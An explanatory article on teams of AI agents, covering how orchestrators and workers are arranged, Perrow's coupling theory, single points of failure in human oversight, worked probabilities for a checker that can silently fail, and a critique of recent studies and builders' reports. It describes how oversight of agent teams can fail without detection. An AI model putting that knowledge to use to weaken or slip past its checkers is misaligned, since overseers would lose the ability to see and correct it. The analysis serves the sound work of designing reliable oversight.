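# Tightly coupled teams of AI agents and single points of failure in their oversight

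## How teams of AI agents are built and what tight coupling means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until it returns an answer. A team of agents, which researchers usually call a multi-agent system, splits one task among several agents and passes results between them. Developers build such teams to run parts of a task at the same time, to give each agent its own tools and instructions, or to have one agent check another's work.

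Agents in a team depend on each other, and engineers call this coupling. Coupling is tight when a fault in one part quickly affects others, with little slack or delay and few substitutes to absorb it. Oversight is the set of arrangements that let the people responsible for a team see what it does, correct it and stop it. These people can seldom read every message the agents exchange, so their oversight often depends on one component, such as the agent in charge, a monitoring program or a log. That component is a single point of failure if its failure alone is enough to make oversight fail.

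### Agents, orchestrators and workers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the loop. An agent has a language model for reasoning, a set of tool calls it may make, a memory, and a rule π that turns everything seen so far into the next action. At step t, the agent picks the action a(t) = π(h(t)) from its history h(t), the environment returns an observation o(t), and the software appends both to the history for step t + 1. Once the history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at one time, the software has to cut some of it.

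Some programs that call a language model several times don't fit this definition. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the model calls beforehand. The report adds that workflows also suffer from cascading errors, so the distinction matters less for reliability than one might expect.

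Suppose a bicycle maker wants a report on the market for electric bicycles. One agent could write all of it, or five agents could each write a section: market size, competitors, prices, regulation, and a three-year sales forecast. If five agents write it, another agent has to read the request, split it into those parts, assign them and combine the results. That agent is the orchestrator (some developers say lead agent or planner), and the five are workers (or subagents, or delegates). The orchestrator is often also the checker. A checker is any agent, program or person that inspects an agent's output or actions and can reject them.

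The single agent's one real advantage over the team is that everything it has found sits in one history. In a team, each agent has to compress what it knows into messages, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". For example, the worker on market size may discover that its best source counts only bicycles sold in shops. If it sends the forecasting worker only the figure, the forecasting worker won't know that the number leaves out online sales. The orchestrator could in principle spot the gap, but the workers mostly could not, since, as Reid and colleagues point out, delegates generally have no view of the full task. For the same reason, if the orchestrator splits the task badly, it harms every section at once.

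### Who can send messages to whom

The pattern of permitted messages in a team is its topology. Kim and colleagues distinguish four.

In an independent team, each worker sends its result only to an aggregator. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept their version simple, so the aggregator joins the answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. If the section on competitors gives the market size as two million bicycles and the forecast gives it as three million, both figures go into the report.

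In a centralized team, each worker exchanges messages only with one orchestrator. The team works in rounds, so the orchestrator can send the forecast back with a question about the three million. Depending on how the developer has set it up, the orchestrator may also decide how to merge the workers' answers, whether to override one of them, what the team remembers from one round to the next, and when to stop.

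A decentralized team has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other agent, and they debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that can talk, so five agents form 10 pairs and ten agents form 45.

The hybrid topology keeps the orchestrator and adds a limited number of direct links between workers. The forecasting worker could then ask the market-size worker directly what its figure covers.

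These arrangements differ in how many model calls they make. If each agent may take up to k steps, an independent team of n workers makes on the order of n × k calls, a centralized team with r rounds makes r × n × k, and a decentralized team with d rounds of debate makes d × n × k. With five workers, ten steps and three rounds, the independent team makes roughly 50 calls and the other two make roughly 150, not counting the orchestrator's own calls. Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues measured large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

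Some real deployments don't fit neatly into any of the four. Reid and colleagues describe a setting where one company's personnel, finance and IT departments each run a long-lived agent with its own standing job, and the agents find and contact one another when their work overlaps. They have no common task to split, so there is no obvious place for an orchestrator, but a new employee's payroll still depends on all three agents.

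### Four ways agents come to depend on one another

A topology shows which agents can send messages but omits much of what the agents depend on. It helps to distinguish four kinds of dependence.

An agent forecasting sales may need another agent's estimate of the market size, and an error in that estimate becomes an error in the forecast. This is error propagation, the passing of a mistake from one agent to others that build on its work. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a bar chart in a quarterly sales report. A purchasing agent orders raw materials based on the forecast, and other agents plan production and arrange shipping. A human buyer might question an odd number, but Reid and colleagues say that a language-model agent typically accepts the flawed input and builds on it, so each step compounds the mistake.

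An agent may also have to wait for another, even if it doesn't use the other's output. If an orchestrator closes a round only when all five workers have replied, the round lasts as long as the slowest worker takes, and one worker stuck in a loop holds up the whole report even if its section is minor. An approval step makes the team wait for a person in the same way. A time limit reduces this dependence by letting the orchestrator continue after, say, ten minutes with four sections and mark the fifth as missing.

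Agents that edit the same state depend on each other even if they exchange no messages. Suppose all five workers keep their figures in one spreadsheet. The pricing worker converts a column from euros to dollars, and a minute later the forecasting worker, which read the sheet before the change, multiplies the column by the exchange rate again. Kim and colleagues use a formal definition in which the shared environment is separate from the topology, so even an independent team, whose workers exchange no messages, can have this problem. Giving each worker a separate copy would reduce it, but whoever merged the copies at the end would have to resolve conflicts.

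Finally, agents may run on the same model or the same outside service. If the company that hosts the model has an outage, every agent stops. A subtler problem is that copies of a model share its weaknesses. If the model tends to misread a certain sort of chart, all five agents running on it will tend to make the same mistake. Agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. This can happen without any contact between the agents, so a diagram of their messages would not reveal it.

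### Perrow's two dimensions

The study of tight coupling as a cause of accidents owes most to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow classified systems along two dimensions, coupling and interactive complexity. HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*, an essay on the governance of technical systems, quotes him on both. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so what happens in one directly affects the other. Interactive complexity means that a component can interact with others "outside the normal production sequence", whether or not anyone designed it to.

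Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, breaks tight coupling and interactive complexity down into traits that an observer can look for. In a tightly coupled system, processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. The only buffers and substitutes are those that designers put in, while loosely coupled systems often have spare options that nobody planned. Signs of interactive complexity include feedback loops, controls that affect one another, indirect information about the state of the system, and operators with a limited understanding of it.

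Tight coupling and complex interactions can occur separately. In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, so people can understand what broke but cannot isolate it. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and operators would have easily handled any of the four on its own. Perrow called this kind of event a system accident, or a normal accident. According to Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), complexity makes the failures interact and tight coupling makes them cascade.

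For the bicycle report, coupling depends as much on what surrounds the agents as on the agents themselves. If the team runs overnight and software emails the result to retailers at six in the morning, no one has a chance to catch a wrong figure before the retailers receive it. If an editor has the draft for a day, the same agents in the same topology are part of a much more loosely coupled system. Human oversight needs this time for correction. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise describes a tightly coupled system as one with rapidly sequenced interactions and little room for intervention.

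Writers on AI use the word "coupling" in ways that can seem to conflict. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies Perrow's theory to AI systems, holds that decentralization reduces coupling and increases complexity, while centralization does the opposite. Kim and colleagues, on the other hand, describe their decentralized team as "fully coupled". The disagreement is mostly verbal. Kim and colleagues are counting message links, and a team in which everyone debates with everyone has the most. Perrow's concern was slack and substitutes, and a debating team may have plenty of both if it can carry on after losing a member. A team with one orchestrator has fewer links but cannot spare the orchestrator. (Perrow also drew a dilemma from his two dimensions about where authority should sit, since tight coupling favors central decisions and complexity favors local ones.)

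Agent teams have one source of slack that nuclear plants lack. When a worker crashes, the orchestrator can start another copy with the same instructions, often within seconds. This helps only with failures the orchestrator can detect. It does not replace a worker that confidently reports a wrong number, because that worker has not crashed.

It is open to dispute how far Perrow's theory predicts accidents rather than just describing them. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that he identified the right two characteristics, complexity and tight coupling, but find his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable too pessimistic. They mainly object that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which means having more than one component able to do or check the same thing. Designers can also remove hazards,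 simplify systems or decouple their parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. According to the review of accident models, nuclear weapon systems have also had very low accident rates, even though they rank as complex and tightly coupled. For agent teams, Perrow's dimensions are probably safer to use as a list of things to inspect than as a forecast.

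### Single points of failure and common-cause failures

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system, or its oversight, fail. Engineers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power spend much of their effort removing such points. *Complexity, Control and Sociological Models*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes the layers of redundant mechanisms and procedures that usually result, which keep the failure of one component from leading directly to a bad outcome. Even with these layers, several small failures can combine to cause what Perrow calls a system accident. Many agent teams still have single points of failure. In a centralized team, the orchestrator splits the task, merges the answers and often does the only checking, and no other component can take over these jobs unless the developer has added one.

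A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason. Perrow's nearest term is "common-mode connections", which he lists among the signs of complexity. The outage that stops all five workers is a common-cause failure, and so is the chart that all five misread. Common-cause failures and single points of failure call for different remedies. Adding a second orchestrator removes a single point of failure if the two can fail separately. But if both run on the same model with the same instructions, a misleading input may make both fail together.

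### Five workers and one checker

Some simple arithmetic shows how much can rest on one checker. Suppose that each of the five workers makes a serious error with probability 0.1, that one serious error anywhere spoils the report, and that nobody checks. The report is sound only if all five sections are, so the probability of a spoiled report is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

If each worker is right 90% of the time, their errors thus spoil the report about 40% of the time. With ten workers, errors would spoil it 65% of the time.

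Now put a checker between the workers and the finished report. It catches 80% of the errors, the team repairs whatever it catches, and it never rejects sound work. An error now gets through from any one worker with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability of a spoiled report falls to

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)^5 ≈ 0.10.

If the checker stops working, the figure goes back to 41%, even though the workers are no worse than before. The reports may look the same from outside. If the checker is not working for one report in ten and nobody notices, the long-run rate is about 13%.

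A checker can also do damage of its own. Dulac and colleagues recall the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. An orchestrator that checks and merges might "correct" a figure that was right, or drop a paragraph. If it ruins 5% of tasks in this way, independently of the workers, the total becomes

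1 − 0.95 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.14.

This is still far better than having no checker. The checker would have to ruin about 35% of tasks before the team did as badly as it does without one.

The formula leaves out error propagation. Propagation does not raise the 41%, because one error is already enough to spoil the report, but it can make errors harder to detect. If the forecast is based on a wrong market size, the two sections agree with each other, and a checker that looks for contradictions finds none.

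A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for agents that share a model. Dependence among the workers lowers the chance that the report contains an error. If all five always err together, an unchecked report goes wrong 10% of the time instead of 41%, but when it does, every section is wrong. Dependence between the workers and the checker only raises the failure rate. Suppose that half of the workers' errors come from misreadings that the checker shares and never catches, and that it catches 80% of the rest. Each worker then gets an error through with probability 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06, and the report fails with probability 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%, compared with 10% under the original assumption. For this reason, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a preprint that derives error bounds for designs in which an action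 needs a second approval, explicitly accounts for correlation between errors. A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

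## A controlled comparison of five architectures

A developer who replaces one agent with a team usually changes several things at once. The team may have better prompts, more tools or a larger budget, any of which could explain a higher score. Kim and colleagues, at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, tried to change only the topology and the model. They first posted their results in December 2025. The version that Google announced the next month covered 180 configurations, each a combination of one model, one topology and one set of tasks. A later version covers 260. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

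### The design

The comparison includes a single agent and the four team topologies: independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid. Each team had three workers, and the centralized and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator. The comparison tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in each role, ranging from small models such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every configuration on a benchmark used the same task prompts and tools.

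The tasks came from six benchmarks. Finance-Agent has questions for an entry-level financial analyst, most of which would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In PlanCraft, the agent crafts an item in Minecraft from the materials it holds. BrowseComp-Plus tests research across several websites, and WorkBench gives agents 16 tools for office work such as email and scheduling. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in open-source software, and in Terminal-Bench they do system administration and similar jobs from a command line. All six need repeated rounds of action and feedback. Earlier studies of agent teams had mostly used questions with a single answer, where several agents can vote and their errors tend to cancel out.

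Kim and colleagues also tried to give every configuration the same amount of computation, and they report a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). According to their appendix, however, the single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the decentralized team could take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the centralized team's workers 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. The centralized team also had only about a third as many successes per token as the single agent, although the two succeeded almost equally often (46.3% and 46.6%). The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the match leaves out the messages between agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also found no description of a token limit that the software enforced during a run. So the teams probably had more computation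 than the single agent. If they did, their losses are more striking, but some of their gains may come from extra computation rather than from coordination.

### Results by task

The table gives the single agent's mean success rate across models and the change for three of the teams relative to that rate. For example, +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
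|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Minecraft crafting (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

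The hybrid team mostly scored close to the centralized or the decentralized team. It gained 73.1% on financial analysis and lost 39.1% on Minecraft crafting, the smallest loss of any team on that task.

The mean change across all teams and tasks is −0.3%. Kim and colleagues report an interval of −58.7% to +77.2%, which describes how widely the outcomes vary, not the uncertainty in the mean. A developer who knew only the mean would expect a team to make no difference, and would be badly wrong on financial analysis or Minecraft.

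### Why financial analysis gained and Minecraft lost

Kim and colleagues read the execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did, to explain the two extremes. On a question about a merger, the single agent did a shallow search of the news, then a shallow search of company filings, and spent its next five turns following one lead after another. In the centralized team, one worker researched regulation and news, a second researched company filings, and a third researched the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. No worker had to wait for another, so the team searched more widely.

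In Minecraft, the single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. The centralized team split the same job among three workers. One researched the recipe, which any agent can look up instantly, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did necessary work. The team also used tokens on messages about a task that needed almost no discussion.

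These are two chosen examples, and a sensible orchestrator could have given the whole crafting job to one worker. Still, they illustrate Perrow's distinction between coupling and complexity. Crafting is tightly coupled because its steps have a fixed order and each depends on the state left by the previous one. The parts of a financial analysis are loosely coupled until someone combines them. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, partly based on how much worse teams performed on it. Financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft crafting (0.419) scored almost the same, although one had the biggest gain from using teams and the other the biggest loss.

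On financial analysis, the independent team raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to about 55%, even though its workers exchanged no messages. The centralized team reached 63.1%. About 20 of its 28 percentage points of improvement were therefore possible without coordination, and the orchestrator added roughly the other eight, so most of the benefit on this task came from parallel work rather than close dependence between agents. On web research, the independent team's success rate was about a third lower than the single agent's, while the centralized team's was roughly the same, so the orchestrator's work was necessary just to keep up with one agent.

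### Coordination overhead

Coordination overhead is the extra computation a team spends on communicating, relative to one agent on the same task. Kim and colleagues calculate it from turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns.

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. The independent team took 11.4, an overhead of 58%. The decentralized team took 26.1 (263% overhead), the centralized team 27.7 (285%) and the hybrid team 44.3 (515%). The hybrid team's extra turns did not give it a higher mean success rate than the centralized team; its rate was 45.2%, about one percentage point lower.

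Overhead hurts most under a fixed budget. If a trial really has 4,800 tokens, a single agent can use about 670 on each turn, a centralized team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110. An agent that must track which materials are left in a crafting grid may run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. A larger budget would ease this constraint, and 4,800 tokens is small for current agents. In Yang and Shi's tests, a single agent running on GPT-5 mini wrote about 21,000 tokens per conversation with an airline customer.

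Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns and concluded that it grows faster than the number of agents. With n agents, it is

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers infer a hard ceiling at three or four agents, beyond which each agent has too little budget to reason well. But when they tested teams of up to nine agents, the weaker model they tried, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the centralized team had diminishing returns after five. The curve also comes from averages over whole topologies, so it mixes the effects of adding agents and changing how they communicate.

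### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most quoted finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. In a January 2026 post for Google, Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. By that description, the numbers would be strong evidence for putting one checker in the middle of every team.

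In the paper, the numbers mean something else. Kim and colleagues define two measures there. The task-level measure compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate.

The trace-level measure is meant to capture the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the execution traces. The paper describes the measure in words but gives no formula. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level, as are 7.8 for the decentralized team and 5.1 for the hybrid.

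The 17.2 figure cannot be a multiple of the failure rate. The single agent succeeds 46.6% of the time on average, so it fails 53.4% of the time. A team that failed at everything would have a failure rate only 1 / 0.534 ≈ 1.87 times as high.

Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their table of mean success rates gives lower ratios for most teams:

| Topology | Mean success | Failure rate | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
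|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Only the independent team falls within the range of 1.1 to 1.3. The other three teams fail about as often as a single agent. The averages also don't match their caption, which refers to all six benchmarks. Those for the single agent, the independent team and the centralized team agree with the original four. Averaging over all six lowers the independent team's ratio to about 1.14 and raises the centralized team's to about 1.03, so the comparison hardly changes.

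The ratios also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis the centralized team's ratio is 0.369 / 0.651 ≈ 0.57, so it had over 40% fewer failures than the single agent. On Minecraft crafting its ratio is 1.66, and the independent team's is 1.92. Failures can therefore rise sharply even when an orchestrator checks everyone's work.

The meaning of the trace-level factor is unclear. It is defined as a measure of coordination failures, but it is highest for the independent team, whose agents do not coordinate. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors by type, they counted no coordination failures in that team. They also use only one value of the factor for each topology, across all tasks and models. With just five values, a statistical model can hardly separate the factor from the other differences between the topologies.

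The factor is a poor predictor of success. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, its main effect is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). They suggest that overhead and efficiency better explain the differences between topologies. A high factor was still significantly associated with worse results when the single agent was already good (p = 0.022, or 0.030 after a stricter correction). The factor may therefore carry some information, but much less than readers might expect given how well known it is.

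The error types offer more direct evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Agents left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases in the centralized team and 24.1% in the independent one. Logical contradictions occurred in 9.1% and 16.8% of cases, respectively, and accumulated numerical errors in 18.3% and 23.2%. These reductions, by factors of between 1.3 and 3, are useful and much more believable than a comparison of 17.2 with 4.4. However, Kim and colleagues observed errors as they arose and did not plant known ones to follow their spread. They also did not disable or corrupt the orchestrator to see what the team would do without its checks.

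Both factors come from Kim and colleagues, though they are sometimes credited to Cemri and colleagues, who published a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems in 2025. Kim and colleagues used that taxonomy as a starting point for sorting errors.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' main practical finding is that a team stops helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. As the single agent improves, a team has fewer mistakes to fix, and eventually the overhead of coordination outweighs the benefit of fixing them.

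The number 45% comes from the regression, which predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms. Two of them involve only the number of agents and the single agent's success rate. Let x be the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect of adding agents is then proportional to

0.040 − 0.236x.

This reaches zero at x ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The regression predicts a gain from more agents below that point and a loss above it.

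The estimate of the crossing point is very imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exactly right, the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

A more basic difficulty is that the 260 configurations come from six benchmarks. Results on the same benchmark resemble one another, so in some respects there are only six independent observations. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, the p-value for the −0.236 rises from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. Their finding that coordination hurts performance especially on tasks with many tools also loses significance (p rises from 0.002 to 0.205). They still call the saturation effect their most robust result, because the single agent's success rate remains significant after the correction (p = 0.004).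 But that term shows only that teams do better on tasks where one agent does better, not that teams *help* less on such tasks, which is the claim behind the threshold.

Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted a gain or a loss in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Judging by the results for individual models, the one miss appears to be GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 65% of the tasks alone and 70% in its best team. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so each success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

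The check also compares the single agent with whichever of the four teams did best, but a developer has to pick a team before knowing the results. In the nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, the best team always beat it, while the centralized team won five, tied two and lost two. On Terminal-Bench as a whole, where single agents averaged well below 45%, the centralized team did considerably worse than one agent.

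Yang and Shi point out another problem with comparing a gain to its own baseline. Suppose that one agent and a team can both solve 45% of some kind of task. If the single agent scores 35% through bad luck, the team will seem to help by 10 points, and if it scores 55% through good luck, the team will seem to hurt by 10. The gain will appear to fall as the baseline rises, even if teams make no difference.

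They express this as a formula. If β is the true slope of the gain against ability, the measured slope tends toward

λβ − (1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real ability rather than luck. With 20 tasks and a success rate of 45%, luck alone has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If real ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, λ is about 0.76. The measured slope would then be −0.24 with no true effect at all, so that each 10 points of baseline appear to cost the team 2.4 points of gain. Luck does not easily account for the whole result, though. Yang and Shi simulated a check of this size and found that chance alone would produce 15 correct predictions out of 16 only 1% of the time, but even a real effect would do so only 4% of the time.

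The regression is only modestly useful as a general forecasting tool. It explains about 37% of the variation in configurations that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it. A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the coordination measures add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the full version identifies the best topology for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But when they tried it on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would be best.

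Those three models did fit the idea of saturation. GPT-5.2 completed 45% of the web tasks when working alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

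### Strong and weak models in one team

In most of the experiments, every agent in a team ran on the same model. Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark to learn where a strong model is most useful. The results for centralized teams follow, separated by the company that made the models.

| Models (strong and weak) | All strong | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers |
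|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

With all three companies' models, the team did better with strong workers than with a strong orchestrator, and Kim and colleagues conclude that worker capability matters more. The gaps are only two to five points on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Chance could easily produce a gap that size in any one comparison, although they all favor strong workers.

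The comparison also sets three workers against one orchestrator. Replacing all three GPT-5 workers with the weaker model cost the team 15 points, and replacing the orchestrator alone cost it 13. For Gemini the losses were 19 and 14. Agent for agent, the orchestrator had by far the larger effect, as one would expect of a component whose instructions reach every worker. Only the Claude team lost almost nothing with a weaker orchestrator. (A chart in the paper gives the all-strong Claude team 32% instead of 43%, which would turn its small loss into a large gain. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

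Centralized teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points below the all-strong ones on average. Mixed decentralized teams scored 2 points above, mostly because of the stronger model in each. None of these tests measured whether agents running on different models make different mistakes, which would matter most for a checker.

### Tests by other researchers in 2026

The models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have overtaken them. If the threshold is real, teams should help on fewer tasks as models improve, because a single agent will pass 45% on more of them. Yang and Shi summarize several studies consistent with this. Another study they summarize, by Li and colleagues (2026), also found a lower limit, with small models failing to collaborate at all. Yang and Shi also cite stricter comparisons of cost. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal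 thinking budgets, and the single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, at up to ten times the cost.

Yang and Shi's October 2026 experiment is the most direct test of the 45% rule. They tested the rule in customer service, where an agent talks with a simulated customer and changes records under a written policy. Their centralized team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and a policy advisor. They ran about 7,950 conversations on airline, retail and telecom tasks with six models, and published their plan before starting. The software limited each team's tokens to four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

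In the 13 combinations of model and task that passed Yang and Shi's technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and about equally well in one. The average loss in their main analysis was 28 percentage points. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two, using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens, and still scored 10 points lower in the other. The only clear gain in the study, 10 points for GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, appeared when they used a different model to play the customer.

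About a third of the team's conversations ended because it ran out of tokens, and these account for 74% of the average loss. There is no clear evidence that the team made up for this by being safer. It made a wrongful change to the records in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, but this difference could be due to chance. The team also failed more often to make a change that the customer needed.

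These results do not refute the rule for the tasks on which Kim and colleagues derived it. In a conversation, the task emerges bit by bit, so an orchestrator cannot divide it up in advance as it can with a financial analysis. Also, only two combinations were below the threshold. Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the team as well. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the tools it told another agent to use. Only 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written, while Yang and Shi's plan had required 90%. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment.

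A further comparison tested whether the division of work explained the team's low success rate. It used a single agent that followed the same cycle of planning and reviewing within one history, under the same token limit. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 12% for the team and 34% for the ordinary single agent. With GPT-5 nano on the same tasks, the planning and reviewing agent scored 27% and the team 19%. But this agent could see the tool descriptions and the team's orchestrator could not, so the gap reflects both the division of work and the information that the orchestrator lacked as a result.

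## Builders' reports: one lead agent, one continuous thread, or many agents on one codebase

In Kim and colleagues' comparison, a single agent took about seven turns per task. Companies that build agent teams work on much longer jobs, from research reports to programs of a million lines. Three such companies, Anthropic, Cognition and Cursor, have described in some detail what they built and what broke. All three wrote about their own products, mostly without controlled comparisons. Their accounts of failure are therefore more credible than their claims of improvement, because they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

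In June 2025, Cognition told developers not to build agent teams, and the next day Anthropic explained how it had built one, so the two companies' advice at first seemed to conflict.

### Anthropic's research system

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the centralized team behind Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions that need a long search of the web or a company's documents. The orchestrator reads the user's question, plans the search and saves the plan outside its own history, because the software cuts that history once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five workers, which search at the same time, and each sends back a summary of its findings. The orchestrator can start more workers if the findings leave gaps. Once the orchestrator has enough information, another agent matches the report's claims to sources.

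Much of the early trouble came from the instructions the orchestrator wrote for its workers, which could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a worker looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each worker an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its part. The orchestrator also needed rules about team size, since early versions started 50 workers for simple questions. Under these rules, looking up a fact takes one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison takes two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than ten workers.

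Better briefs make the workers more useful but also make the team depend more on whoever writes the briefs. Anthropic found that small changes to the orchestrator could change the workers' behavior in ways its engineers did not predict.

Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on its internal research test. In Anthropic's example, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Anthropic gives neither the underlying scores nor the number of questions, so outsiders cannot check the figure or tell how much of it is due to chance.

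The team also used more computation. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Some of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the extra tokens, which a single agent could also use up to the limit of its history. Anthropic also found that switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

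Kim and colleagues found almost no gain from a centralized team on web research. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues aimed for a small token budget, which left little room for several workers to search widely, while Anthropic designed its system for questions that take more work than fits in a single history. Anthropic also says that its team does best on questions with many independent parts, and a list of companies is a very clear example.

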